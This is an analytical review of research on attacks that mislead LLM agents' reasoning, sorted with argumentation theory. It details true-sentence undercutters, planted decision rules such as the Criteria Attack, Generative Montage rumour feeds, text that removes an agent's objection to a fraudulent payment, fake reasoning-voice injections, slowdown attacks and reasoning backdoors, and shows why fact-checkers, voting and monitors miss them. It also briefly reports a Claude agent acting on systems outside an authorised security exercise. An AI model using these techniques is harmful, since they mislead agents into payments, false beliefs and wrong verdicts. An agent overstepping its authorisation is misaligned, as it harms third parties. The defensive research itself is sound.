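The smallest Qwen model called nearly every function safe, recognising only 31 of the 500 vulnerable functions and clearing 471 of the 500 benign ones. The attack then succeeded on 92% of the benign functions the model had cleared. These false alarms would waste a reviewer's time, but the model had shown almost no ability to tell the two kinds of function apart, so there may have been no inference to defeat. GPT-5.4 is a better test because it had recognised 301 vulnerable functions and cleared 388 benign ones. The attack reversed 38% of its correct judgements on vulnerable functions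 and 36% of those on benign ones.

Even the stronger models' scores may overstate what they understood. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested models on vulnerable functions paired with their repaired versions. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, judged both functions correctly in only 7% to 18% of PrimeVul pairs. On a larger collection, 37 of 68 models were statistically indistinguishable from one that flags functions at a fixed rate. Most models tended to give both versions the same verdict, which suggests that they were responding to the text the versions share.

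The benchmark's labels are also a problem. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, examined 151 genuinely vulnerable functions from three similar datasets, and in every case a reviewer needed information from outside the function to tell that it was vulnerable. For instance, a division by zero is a flaw only if some other part of the program can supply the zero. They did not study PrimeVul, but *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes the same limitation there, even though PrimeVul's makers tried to isolate changes to single functions. A careful reviewer who saw only the function would often have to say that the code does not show whether it is vulnerable. The test did not allow that answer, so in such cases the attack replaces one unsupported verdict with another.

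The medical answers have better support, but they are also open to argument. The label summarises the conclusion the researchers drew in their abstract, and Jin and colleagues report that a single human matched it 78.0% of the time, about as often as Terra did. Always giving the most common answer would match it 55.2% of the time. The attack's success rate also counts a change from "yes" to "maybe" the same as a change from "yes" to "no", although a sensible person might well move to "maybe" after reading about a real limitation of a study.

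The medical questions provide the best evidence for the attack, because the controls worked there and the stronger models scored well above chance. Using one sentence chosen without feedback, the attacker overturned 26.8% of Terra's correct medical answers and 36.6% of Luna's. These figures are much lower than the headline rates, but they are still high error rates for an agent that summarises medical research.

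### Why truth does not settle what follows

If the planted sentence follows from the evidence, it should not change the answer. For any conclusion $h$, evidence $E$ and sentence $\delta$,

$$E \models \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(h \mid E, \delta) = P(h \mid E).$$

A reasoner that has already fully considered the evidence learns nothing when part of it is repeated. So if the repetition makes it reverse a well-supported answer, the attack has worked without justifiably defeating the inference.

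Defeasible inferences are easy to attack this way because an attacker can always truthfully describe some way they might fail. In the shipment example, someone could point out that a "delivered" entry records the carrier's report and not the customer's confirmation, but the agent already accepted that risk when it relied on the entry. News that this carrier marks parcels "delivered" too early, by contrast, raises the probability of an error in this case. Both remarks concern the link between the entry and the arrival, and both could pass a fact check, but only the news about the carrier should make the agent hold the payment.

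A checker can tell such remarks apart only if it has the agent's conclusion and the amount of doubt the agent had already allowed for. A fact checker has neither. It compares the sentence with the source and passes any true sentence, whatever anyone infers from it.

Hu and colleagues show this happening in their audits. They asked Luna whether each sentence that had misled it agreed with the source. In a separate call, Luna read the whole input and could name one item that looked suspicious.

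| | Medical | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks audited | 438 | 407 |
| Judged to agree with the source | 386 | 390 |
| Planted sentence correctly identified | 33 | 36 |
| Passed the source check and escaped identification | 364 (83.1%) | 370 (90.9%) |
| False alarms on the same inputs without the sentence | 112 | 9 |

The sentences in the fourth row account for about half of all the answers that Luna had first got right, in either domain.

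These figures rely on Luna's judgment of sentences that it wrote and was misled by, so a different judge might be stricter. Its instructions also let it accept reasonable interpretations of the source, not only explicit facts. Such an interpretation may go beyond the source, in which case it can be new evidence and may justify a change of answer. In 52 medical cases and 17 code cases, Luna judged that the sentence did not agree with the source at all, and those cases are closer to ordinary premise attacks.

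The search for a suspicious item was also a weak test. That call did not include the question, so Luna could not judge whether a sentence was relevant to the answer. It was looking for an item that clashed with the rest, and a sentence taken from the source should not. The low detection rates show that a consistency check misses this kind of attack, but a relevance check might still catch it.

Trusting the source more than the sentence would not help either, because preferences do not block undercutters and because the source and the sentence agree. A record of origin could help in the medical test, where the attacker's sentence looked like part of the abstract. An agent that compared the abstract with the publisher's copy would find the extra sentence and could discard it without working out what it implied.

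Hu and colleagues propose, but did not test, a defence that separately checks whether the source supports the new sentence and whether the complete evidence supports the revised answer. These checks would be easier if agents gave reasons in a form that someone could verify. The method in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports the root cause of each potential flaw and the conditions under which it would matter, rather than only a verdict. If Luna had recorded script injection as the root cause in the log example, a reviewer could have seen at once that a note about memory bounds did not address it.

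### Debate among agents that read the same sentence

Hu and colleagues tested whether discussion among several agents would catch a bad inference, using a team of Luna, Phi-4 and a DeepSeek-R1 model. They used only questions that all three had answered correctly without the attack and on which the planted sentence had changed Luna's answer. Each agent read the evidence with the planted sentence in it and answered separately. It then saw the team's answers and reasons, without names, and could revise its own answer. The team's final answer was decided by majority vote.

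The researchers chose 232 cases in which the team was right before the debate and 232 in which it was wrong, so team error started at 50.0%. After the debate, the team had switched from right to wrong in 55 cases and from wrong to right in 11, which raised the error to 59.5%.

For other starting points, let $\epsilon$ be the share of teams that are wrong before the debate, $c$ the share of correct teams that become wrong and $r$ the share of wrong teams that recover. The error afterwards is

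$$\epsilon' = \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\,c - \epsilon\, r.$$

Here $c$ was 23.7% and $r$ was 4.7%. If these rates stayed the same, debate would increase the error rate unless more than five sixths of the teams were already wrong. An initial error rate of 10% would rise to about 31%. But both rates come from cases where one team member had already been fooled, and they would probably differ on ordinary questions.

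The researchers' choice of cases also made recovery harder. In the code half of the experiment, they picked wrong teams whose three members all agreed, so no member could argue for the correct answer. Correct teams did not have to be unanimous and could include a member arguing for a wrong answer. The researchers also did not test agents that reconsidered without seeing one another's messages, so some of the changes may come from simply answering again.

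Debate would add little protection in this test because the evidence that every agent read already contained the planted sentence, so three agents accepting it provided no more independent support than one. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, an aggregating agent made no errors when it received the original source as well as a misled worker's report.

### Models also keep conclusions they should drop

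Besides changing conclusions too readily, models can fail to change them when new facts require it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave nine models general rules about invented objects and then added facts one at a time. Formal rules determined the right answer at every step, and the invented words kept the models from relying on prior knowledge. Nearly all the models handled facts that supported their current conclusion more accurately than facts that defeated it. Several correctly identified a new fact as weakening a conclusion but still kept the conclusion.

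The models and tasks differ from those in the one-relation study, so the two sets of error rates are not comparable. But the findings suggest that models can both abandon a sound answer because of an irrelevant caveat and keep an answer that a real exception has defeated. Hu and colleagues suggest testing any defence on both genuine and misleading updates, and counting how often the model responds correctly to each.

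## Attacks that add an inference instead of defeating one

The one-relation attack weakens an inference that the agent has already made. An attacker can also supply a new inference, either by stating a decision rule for the agent to apply or by arranging true facts so that the agent connects them wrongly. A third method is to remove a doubt that was stopping the agent from taking a risky step. These classifications are again interpretations of the researchers' results.

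### Planted decision rules

Suppose an agent filters a user's email, and one message contains a planted notice that only emails with links now count as spam. The message has no link, so the agent lets it through. *Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) uses this example to introduce a type of attack that meets three conditions: the task instruction stays the same, no planted text directly commands a verdict or a change of task, and the verdict differs from the one the model gives without the planted text.

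The Criteria Attack presents a typical feature of spam as a required one. An attacking model collects common reasons for calling a message spam and picks one or two that do not apply to the message in question. The planted text presents these as the official criteria for spam, followed by a check of the message against them and the conclusion that it is legitimate.

This reasoning is poor because the absence of a typical feature is usually weak evidence. If 60% of spam and 30% of legitimate mail contain links, finding no link multiplies the odds of spam by

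$$\frac{1-0.6}{1-0.3} \approx 0.57.$$

A message with 20 to 1 odds of being spam would still have odds of about 11 to 1. An agent that accepts the planted rule multiplies the odds by zero instead, which rules out spam entirely.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on spam, toxic comments and negative film reviews, with two possible labels in each task. They measured the share of initially correct labels that changed. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the attack changed 92.7% of the correct spam labels, and the most effective of three prompt-based defences lowered this only to 86.9%. An attack that combined several ways of overriding the task changed 100% without a defence and 64.2% with the same defence.

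Another override method, Topic Attack, was stronger on this model. It leads the conversation gradually towards a planted instruction, and it succeeded every time on all three tasks, with or without the prompt defences. It needed about 400 tokens, twice as many as the Criteria Attack. On the larger Gemma-3-27B, its success rate fell as low as 45.6% under one defence, while the Criteria Attack stayed above 93% throughout.

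Liu and colleagues argue that defences against planted instructions miss planted criteria. Their results with StruQ, which trains a model to follow only a separate instruction channel, support this. On every task, the Criteria Attack succeeded more often than any override attack, with success rates of 47% to 59%. The evidence from SecAlign, which trains models to prefer responses that ignore planted instructions, is mixed. The Criteria Attack succeeded in only 15.2% of cases on toxic comments and 22.8% on reviews. On spam it succeeded in 55.3% of cases, but Topic Attack succeeded in 84.8%.

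A monitor that looks for abandoned tasks would find little evidence of the Criteria Attack. When the system prompt also told Gemma to answer in a particular data format, the model did so 98% of the time under the Criteria Attack, but at most 49% under the override attacks.

### What the rule does without the argument

The full attack also argues for the wrong label, so it is partly a rebutting attack. Liu and colleagues tested reduced versions, which give a better idea of what the rule contributes. These are the success rates on Qwen3-4B without defences:

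| Planted text | Toxic comments | Negative reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria the item fails, with reasoning | 89.9% | 78.2% | 92.7% |
| One such criterion, with reasoning | 86.6% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Randomly chosen criteria, with reasoning | 68.5% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Criteria the item fails, without reasoning | 61.6% | 35.3% | 59.2% |

The attack in the last row is the closest to a pure planted rule, and it still changed between a third and three fifths of the correct labels. Added text does not always have this effect, since one of the override attacks changed almost none of this model's labels. The gap between the first and last rows may overstate the value of the reasoning, because the bare rule was only about a quarter as long as the first row's text, and in the persuasion experiments even meaningless padding made a message more effective.

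The attacker also doesn't need to see the victim's data. Criteria drawn from 1,000 invented emails changed 97.9% of Gemma's correct labels on real ones. Across the five victim models and three tasks, the attack tended to work better where the victim had been more accurate (a correlation of 0.616). Liu and colleagues suggest that models do well on easy tasks by using shortcuts, and that a planted shortcut can replace those.

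### False premise, rival warrant or new category

The notice about links can be read as a false premise about what the user wants. A fact checker could compare it with the user's instruction, but instructions to filter spam rarely define spam, so the checker may find no contradiction.

The notice also works as a warrant, because it licenses the step from "no link" to "not spam". Let $m$ mean that the message is spam, $a$ that it asks for a password, and $l$ that it contains a link. The agent's own rule is $r_7$: $a \Rightarrow m$, and the planted rule is $r_8$: $\neg l \Rightarrow \neg m$. The two arguments rebut each other. Both start from true observations about the message, so ranking them by the source of their premises does not separate them. The attacker planted the rule, and the ranking is not based on where rules came from.

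Two equal rebuttals would leave the message undecided, but the word "only" undercuts $r_7$, because if only a link counts, a request for a password does not. The argument for "not spam" then has no undefeated counterargument and becomes justified, as the payment to account Z did.

A planted rule is therefore hard to place in any one of the three kinds, because the kinds describe relations between arguments and a rule is something the agent uses to build arguments. It seems clearest to say that the adversary adds a rule, and then to identify the attack relations that follow. In this example, they are a rebuttal and an undercutter.

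A defence against this attack has to decide who may set the criteria for a task. A policy of not taking instructions from outside text does not settle this, because the notice reads as information. The agent could record that the email states a rule about links but not apply the rule, since the sender has no say in how the user's filter classifies the message. But the agent can't reject every rule it finds in a document. To fill in a tax form, for example, it has to follow the rules printed on the form.

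### True fragments and an unstated link

Generative Montage leaves the attacker's rule unstated and relies on the agent to supply it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, introduced the method in January and named it after the film technique of placing shots side by side so that viewers infer a connection. In November, Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, published a larger analysis. If $E$ is the selected evidence and $h^*$ the attacker's claim, the attack succeeds when

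$$\text{every post is true}, \qquad E \not\models h^*, \qquad \text{the agent accepts } h^*.$$

The claim need not be false. The test claims were rumours labelled false or unverified, and some may have been true, so the experiment measures how often models accept claims without enough evidence.

Three instances of GPT-4.1-mini prepared the posts. A "writer" selected true reports from Twitter and drafted a narrative that favoured the rumour. An "editor" split the draft into posts and ordered them. A "director" rejected additions that the reports did not support and sent back drafts that were not suggestive enough. The posts then appeared under several invented account names, and none presented the rumour as established fact.

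The researchers tested 1,090 rumours from six public events on fourteen models, with five runs per rumour. Each model first summarised the posts, then saw the rumour and judged whether the posts supported it. Twelve of the models accepted the rumours in more than 65% of runs. Acceptance averaged 74.4% for proprietary models and 70.3% for open-weight ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku, the newest model tested, released in October 2025, had the lowest rate, 42.4%. These averages may therefore overstate the danger for current models.

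In one case, the posts mentioned that a police officer was present when the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* began, and later that the officer had died. The agent concluded that the officer was the first victim. In another, a count of 13 people appeared alongside reports of hostages in a Sydney café, and the agent concluded that there were 13 hostages.

In the argument graph, the first case is an argument that has two true premises, that the officer was there at the start and that the officer died, and concludes that the officer was the first to die. Nothing in the agent's graph attacks this argument, so it enters the grounded extension in the first round. A careful reader would have added the undercutter that neither fact gives the order of the deaths. Because the agent's graph lacks this undercutter, the attack succeeds without defeating any argument.

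Generative Montage reverses the one-relation attack, which uses a true sentence to raise a doubt that the agent should dismiss. Generative Montage instead uses true sentences to lead the agent to make an inference that it should doubt. Fact checking and searching for contradictions don't detect the attack, because the posts are true and don't conflict. Ranking sources doesn't help either, because the agent added the faulty link itself.

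### How much the arrangement matters

Hu and colleagues removed parts of the procedure and repeated the test on the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours. With the full procedure, the target models accepted the rumours in 77.0% of runs. This fell to 69.7% without the editor's ordering, 63.5% without the director's feedback, and 26.8% when a single model did the whole job from one prompt. The last figure suggests that the target models would not have accepted most of these rumours from just any set of posts on the topic. The versions also differed in their prompts and number of model calls, so each role's exact contribution is uncertain.

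In a separate test on six open-weight models, the researchers deleted from each feed the post that most increased belief in the rumour when read alone. On average, this reversed the verdict in 15.5% of 223 misleading feeds, compared with 4.8% when they deleted another post at random. Inserting the same posts into ordinary news feeds did not consistently increase belief in the rumour. A post's effect therefore depends heavily on the posts around it, and a filter often has no single sentence it could remove.

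Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini was most susceptible to feeds of 11 to 15 posts and less so to shorter or longer ones, though the content of the feeds also varied. Acceptance rose in both models tested with requests for step-by-step reasoning, from 67.8% to 70.9% in one and from 74.9% to 81.7% in the other. Writing out its reasoning may give a model an opportunity to make the unsupported connection.

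These rates probably overstate how often a model would arrive at the rumour by itself. The models gave their verdicts after seeing the rumour and could answer only "true" or "false", so a model that merely found the rumour plausible could not say so. The researchers also report that the models were highly confident, but the models were rating their own summaries, before they knew which rumour they would judge.

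### Why voting and review did not remove the error

Hu and colleagues then took a majority vote among the five runs. Depending on the model family, the majority still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it entrenches a mistake that most voters make. If each of five independent runs had a 70% chance of accepting a rumour, the chance that at least three would accept it is

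$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{5-k} \approx 84\%.$$

The observed rates were lower than this, presumably because some rumours convinced nearly every run and others convinced few.

A separate model that read the posts and all five reports still accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours. This reviewer was a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had accepted 76.8% of them as an ordinary reader, so a stronger reviewer might do better. But the model had no evidence beyond the posts and reports. The researchers also tested this attack against the Grounded Monitor, which checks whether any single post establishes the claim.

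Agents can make the same mistake when nobody is trying to mislead them. Hu and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which a Claude agent concluded that a real company was part of an authorised security exercise. The company's name resembled that of the fictional target, and its systems were reachable from the exercise network. Neither fact gave the agent permission to touch those systems.

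### Removing an agent's own objection

Even if an agent raises a doubt of this kind, planted text may still remove it. Suppose the electricity bill is now a forgery with a copied sender address, and account A belongs to the forger. The agent's original six arguments still lead to payment. But the agent also checks its payment log and finds that the account number differs from the one it used for earlier bills. Call this finding $x$, and let $r_9$ be the rule $x \Rightarrow \neg r_1$. The rule holds because a matching address is no longer enough to show that a bill is genuine after an unexplained change of account. The resulting argument, $O$, undercuts $G$, and the agent rightly withholds the payment.

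The attacker now plants on a web page the claim $b$ that the supplier changed banks last month. A change of bank would explain the new account number, so let $r_{10}$ be the rule $b \Rightarrow \neg r_9$. This gives an argument $Q$ that undercuts $O$. $X$ and $B$ denote the bare statements $x$ and $b$.

| What the agent considers | Enters in the first round | Enters in the second round | Payment |
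|---|---|---|---|
| The forged bill | $E_1, E_2, U, G, D, P$ | Nothing | Made |
| The bill and the agent's objection | $E_1, E_2, U, X, O$ | Nothing | Withheld |
| The bill, the objection and the planted claim | $E_1, E_2, U, X, B, Q$ | $G, D, P$ | Made |

The trust ordering does not affect these results, because undercutting does not depend on preferences and nothing contradicts $b$. The planted claim contains no mention of the bill or request for payment, and the agent can keep believing that the account number is different. Reinstatement now restores a fraudulent payment, although it restored an honest one earlier.

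Undercutting an objection can thus cause an action if the agent already has an argument for acting and only that objection is stopping it. An attacker may use one document to suggest the payment and another to undercut the objection. A filter that examines each document separately could find the second one harmless.

A designer can protect the objection by leaving $r_9$ unnamed, so that no argument can undercut it. The planted claim could then support only an argument that $r_1$ applies after all. That argument would rebut $O$ but lose under the trust ordering because it relies on the web page. Protecting $r_9$ errs on the side of safety, unlike protecting $r_1$. If the supplier really has changed banks, the bill goes unpaid until the user or a trusted record confirms the new account.

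Attackers already plant text that could work this way. For example, the email attack that OpenAI described included a claim that the assistant already had the authorisation it needed. That claim answers an objection the assistant might otherwise have raised, but the reported success rate does not show how much the claim contributed.

Planted text can also imitate the agent's own deliberation. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that the same malicious request never succeeded when written like a user's message, but succeeded up to 50% of the time when written in the agent's own voice, with the markers that normally surround its reasoning. Agents with explicit security rules in their prompts were vulnerable too. The agent may mistake the text for a decision it has already made after considering and dismissing the objections. But the comparison varied the voice of the request, so the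 agent may just be more willing to follow text that looks like its own.

A good enough reason may also prevent the objection from arising. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) shows two traces from an attack that hides an unrelated puzzle in a document. In one, the model writes that the task seems inappropriate and may be an attempt to make it do something problematic. In the other, the planted text gives a more plausible reason for solving the puzzle, and the model starts calculating immediately. Two examples cannot show how common this is, but researchers could test it by planting the same request with and without an answer to the agent's likely objection and counting how often the objection appears in the trace.

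### Attacks with no argumentative content

The puzzle in that attack is irrelevant to the user's question and only uses up computation. Kumar and colleagues increased reasoning about 46-fold on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, while the answers stayed largely correct. The agent reaches the same conclusion after more computation, so the attack neither defeats nor adds an inference about the question. The scheme could classify the reason the attacker gives for solving the puzzle, but not the slowdown. The content of the inserted text still matters. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) found that arbitrary text placed in a robot's surroundings did not reliably slow the robot, but text that seemed to demand reasoning did.

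Forced early stopping has the opposite effect. Cui, Cai and Wang (2025), in *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack*, gave DeepSeek-R1 shortened versions of its own working on subtraction problems, and the model returned an empty answer in 65.3% of the tests. It did not reject an answer or find a reason to doubt one. An early explanation was that the attack made the model produce its end-of-reasoning marker too soon. *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) later revised this explanation, but both versions concern how the model generates text.

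A stop can still affect the argument indirectly by ending the reasoning before a counterargument appears. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), which studies early stopping as a way to save computation, found that stopping early sometimes cut off a correction the model would have made. But *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that further reasoning can turn a correct intermediate answer into a wrong one, so an early stop is not always harmful.

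Optimised nonsense strings also fall outside the scheme, because they contain no claim that could serve as a premise or a reason. Liu and colleagues describe methods that use access to a model's internals to find apparently meaningless text that makes the model disregard its instructions. Some readable text works similarly. Kumar and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which a fixed, irrelevant remark about cats more than tripled the odds of a wrong answer. The remark is a claim, but it gives no reason to change any step of the solution.

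A training-time backdoor is a hidden response to a chosen trigger, which an attacker builds into a model by tampering with its training. In *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a request to check one's reasoning, phrased unusually so that normal requests are unlikely to activate it. The attack made the reasoning on a set of maths problems up to 17 times longer. The response depends on the wording rather than on what is asked, since the usual phrasing asks for the same thing. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) describes a backdoor whose trigger instead makes the model answer without reasoning.

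Some attacks that researchers call backdoors do contain an argument. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides backdoors that affect reasoning into three groups. "Associative" backdoors link a trigger directly to an output and fall outside the scheme. "Passive" ones embed a malicious rule or instruction, and "active" ones use faulty worked examples that teach the model a bad pattern of inference. Passive and active backdoors can both add an inference, much as the Criteria Attack does. But a rule that the attacker trained into the model appears nowhere in the material the agent reads, so a monitor could at most notice the faulty step in the trace but could not find its source.

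## Whether the classification is reliable and useful

The irrelevant puzzle fits none of the three kinds of attack, and the planted decision rule fits more than one. Four tests show how much such gaps and overlaps matter: whether the classes cover the known attacks, whether they exclude one another, whether people working independently put the same attack in the same class, and whether an attack's class predicts which defence works.

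### Coverage, and schemes built on other principles

Other classifications sort attacks by where they enter or what they achieve. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues) presents the Google DeepMind scheme, which sorts attacks by the part of the agent they target. Its categories include semantic manipulation and "content injection traps", which use the difference between what a person sees on a page and what software reads from it. An attacker could put either a false premise or an undercutter in text that people cannot see, so this scheme and the argumentation scheme describe different aspects of the same attack.

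Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* draws on a year of attacks by the company's testers and adds seven failure modes to a list from April 2025. Some are defined by an entry point, such as plugins. Goal hijacking is defined by what the attacker achieves, and session context contamination by a process in which data from early in a session biases later reasoning without triggering a check at any step. A poisoned plugin description that redirects an agent's goal would belong to at least three of the seven. This overlap does little harm because Microsoft intends developers to consider each failure on the list and ask whether it could happen in their system and what would stop it.

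Weng and colleagues built the AgentLure benchmark to test their defence, ARGUS. It has eight injection types, several of which describe what happens to the agent's reasoning. The last column below is an interpretation of the types' short definitions.

| Injection type | What the planted text does | Place in the argumentation scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Makes the agent treat an invented condition as true | Premise attack |
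| Argument | Puts the attacker's values into a valid tool call | Premise attack, usually by replacing a value |
| Reasoning | Supplies evidence or criteria for choosing between options | **Splits:** contrary evidence rebuts, a criterion adds a rule |
| Skill | Hides a harmful step in a seemingly harmless skill (instructions the agent installs) | **Partial fit:** adds a rule |
| Workflow | Changes a series of steps so that the attacker's action looks valid | **Partial fit:** adds a rule or removes an objection |
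| Tool | Makes the agent choose an unintended tool | **No fit:** names the result |
| Memory | Stores harmful content that affects a later task | **No fit:** names the route |
| Handoff | Passes misleading instructions from one agent to another | **No fit:** names the route |

Only two of the eight belong to a single class, and none is an undercutting attack by definition. An attack's result does not determine its class. In tool injection, for example, a page could steer an agent away from its usual payment tool by stating that the tool is offline (a premise attack), that another tool is cheaper (a rebuttal), or that the tool's "success" message only confirms that it received a request (an undercutter).

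The scheme therefore fails the coverage test when used alone. It works better alongside a second label that records the attack's route. A developer can use "memory injection" to decide which component to inspect, and "premise attack" or "undercutting attack" to decide whether to look for a false record or a misleading caveat.

### Rewriting an undercutter as a denied premise

The main objection to the scheme is that an undercutting attack may be an attack on an unstated premise. Johnson (2013) makes this case in *Defeasibility from the perspective of informal logic* with the argument that Tweety is a bird, birds fly, and therefore Tweety flies. If "birds fly" means that most birds fly, the argument is defeasible, and learning that Tweety is a penguin defeats it. If it means that all birds fly, the argument is deductively valid, and the same fact shows that a premise is false. Johnson concludes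 that the argument fails either way, and for the same reason.

In the electricity-bill example, the planted claim that the supplier had given up its email address undercut $r_1$, the rule that led from the matching address to the conclusion that the bill was genuine. To turn the undercutter into a premise attack, one has to add a premise for it to deny, and there are three candidates:

- **Bills from this address are always genuine.** This was false before the attacker wrote anything, because forgers can copy an address. It makes the agent's reasonable inference look like a mistake from the start.
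- **Bills from a supplier's listed address are normally genuine.** This can remain true after one supplier abandons an address, so the planted claim does not deny it. The step from "normally" to this bill is also still defeasible, and an undercutter can still target it.
- **In this case, the matching address shows that the bill is genuine.** The planted claim does give a reason to deny this.

The objection therefore needs the third premise. Call it $j$, and replace $r_1$ with the strict rule $e_1, e_2, j \rightarrow g$. The planted claim now supports $\neg j$ and undermines the argument instead of undercutting it. Contrary to Johnson's conclusion, this changes the result:

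| How the agent's reasoning is written | Planted claim | Payment, no preferences | Payment, trust ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible rule $r_1$ | Undercuts $r_1$ | Overruled | Overruled |
| Strict rule with premise $j$ | Undermines $j$ | Defensible | Justified |

The argument for $\neg j$ uses a premise from the web page, so the trust ordering ranks it below $j$ and it fails. The agent pays even though it still accepts that the supplier has abandoned the address. A developer who writes warrants in as premises therefore gets more protection from planted undercutters, but, as usual, the agent also fails to act on some true warnings.

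Pollock's account of defeasible reasoning contains a reply to the objection. In a passage Johnson quotes, Pollock explains that new information can force someone to retract a defeasible conclusion without retracting anything they inferred it from. The agent that learns about the abandoned address still believes the bill arrived and the addresses match. It has no other premise to give up unless the analyst has supplied one.

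Another reply draws on Toulmin's view of the warrant as a licence to infer. If a challenger asks how the facts support the claim and the arguer adds another premise, the challenger can ask the same question about the enlarged set of premises. *Undercutting Defeat* (McGrath, 2021) discusses a modern version of this problem. Some philosophers hold that nobody can infer a conclusion without taking the premises to support it. If this "taking" is a belief, it presumably needs its own justification, which threatens a regress. McGrath prefers an explanation that avoids the regress by assessing the inference itself. It can be wrong to draw a conclusion even from premises one knows to be true, so an undercutter can target the inference rather than a premise.

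These replies show that an analyst need not add the premise, but an arguer may still state it. *Ranking the annotators* (Peldszus and Stede, 2013) gives the example of someone who wants to tear down a building because it is full of asbestos, and adds that all buildings with hazardous materials should be demolished. An objection to the added sentence challenges a premise. Without that sentence, the same objection would have challenged the link between the asbestos and the demolition.

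The same planted sentence can undercut the inference in a short reasoning trace and deny a premise in a more explicit one. Counting only claims stated in the trace as premises is a workable convention that would make the sorting easier to repeat, but an attack's class would depend partly on how fully the model writes out its reasoning.

### Beliefs about what a belief rests on

Sturgeon argues in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* that undercutters work differently from rebutters. People who taste milk to check whether it has gone off rely on smell more than they realise. Suppose a taster who thinks she relies only on taste decides the milk is fine. Someone she trusts then tells her she is having random hallucinations of smell. By Pollock's definition, this testimony should defeat her belief, because it gives her reason to doubt that her experience depends on the state of the milk.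 Sturgeon thinks she can reasonably keep the belief, since she does not think it rests on smell.

Sturgeon proposes that learning that a source is untrustworthy undercuts a belief exactly when the person thinks the belief is linked to that source, whether or not it really came from there. A rebutter doesn't depend on what the person thinks about the belief's source, because a reason for the opposite conclusion counts against the belief by itself.

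The motivation is a thought experiment by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. A burglar plans to look for an alarm and to break in only if there is none. Before looking, the burglar's estimate of the chance of breaking in depends on whether the house has an alarm. After looking, it no longer does, because the alarm can affect the decision only through what the burglar has now seen. Sturgeon infers that people who observe something update both their view of the world and their view of what that view is based on.

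McGrath accepts the verdict about the milk but limits it to beliefs that come straight from experience. Suppose a pollster learns that 87% of 1,000 randomly chosen Texans say they will vote Republican, and infers that about 87% of Texans will. The pollster then discovers that the respondents answered by flipping coins. This defeats the forecast even if the pollster has never considered what it is based on, or mistakenly believes it is based on something else. McGrath treats Sturgeon's cases as a third kind, "higher-order defeat", in which someone gains a reason to think their belief has an unreliable basis.

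An agent that reasons from search results and tool outputs resembles the pollster more than the milk taster, so the ordinary notion of undercutting seems to apply to it. But a language model can be wrong about its own sources. Suppose it knows an answer from training, but its trace cites a web page it happened to open. Planted text that discredits the page would defeat the argument in the trace without affecting what produced the answer. If the model then drops the answer, the case looks like higher-order defeat, but a monitor that can read only the trace would record it as ordinary undercutting.

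### Attacks on a source's reliability

Attacks on a source are the hardest to classify. In an example of Pollock's that Johnson quotes, Herbert says that not all swans are white, and Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark gives no reason to doubt that Herbert made the claim or to think that all swans are white, so Pollock classes the remark as an undercutter.

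An attack's class changes with small differences in what the agent has written down. If the trace includes "Herbert is reliable" as a premise, Simon's remark is a premise attack. If the agent stored the claim about swans without recording who made it, the remark has no target. On Sturgeon's view, the remark works only if the agent thinks its belief came from Herbert.

Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, take credibility out of the argument graph altogether. In their model of political debate, whether an argument $A$ by speaker $X$ is acceptable depends on two factors:

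$$\text{Accept}(A) = \text{LogicalStatus}(A) \times \text{Ethos}(X).$$

$\text{Ethos}(X)$ is 1 if the speaker is credible and 0 if not. A successful attack on the speaker's character sets it to 0, and all of that speaker's arguments fail. An undercutter blocks only the inference it targets and whatever depends on that inference.

The difference matters when an agent reads a planted remark that a bank's system sometimes returns old balances. If the agent treats the remark as an undercutter, it stops relying on one balance. If it instead lowers the bank's credibility to zero, it will also ignore the bank's fraud warnings.

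Attacks on a source can also change the trust ranking that a defence relies on. In the bill example, the developer fixed the ranking in advance, so nothing the agent read could alter it. Suppose the agent updates the ranking as it reads, and planted text causes it to rank the mailbox below the web page. The page's false report that the supplier has already received the money would then defeat the argument for paying.

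It seems best to give attacks on a source their own label and to let only trusted records change a source's rank. The agent still has to take real warnings seriously. In McGrath's example, a careful reader would want to know that a news report rests on a single anonymous source with a personal interest in the story.

### What the text says and what the agent changed

One can sort an attack by comparing the planted text with the agent's argument, or by comparing the agent's traces with and without the text. The second method classifies the effect:

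| Change in the trace | Class by effect |
|---|---|
| The agent drops or replaces a statement it started from | Premise attack |
| It keeps its evidence and adds a reason for the opposite conclusion | Rebutting attack |
| It keeps its evidence but no longer draws the conclusion, and gives no reason for the opposite | Undercutting attack |
| It adds a rule or step that leads to a new conclusion | Added inference |
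| Its answer changes but its stated reasoning does not | Outside the scheme, or the trace is incomplete |

The two methods can disagree. A planted answer rebuts the right answer, but if the model invents a false fact to support it, the trace will show a changed premise. Sometimes only the first method is possible. The published account of the note about memory bounds that misled the code reviewer, for instance, omits the reviewer's reasoning.

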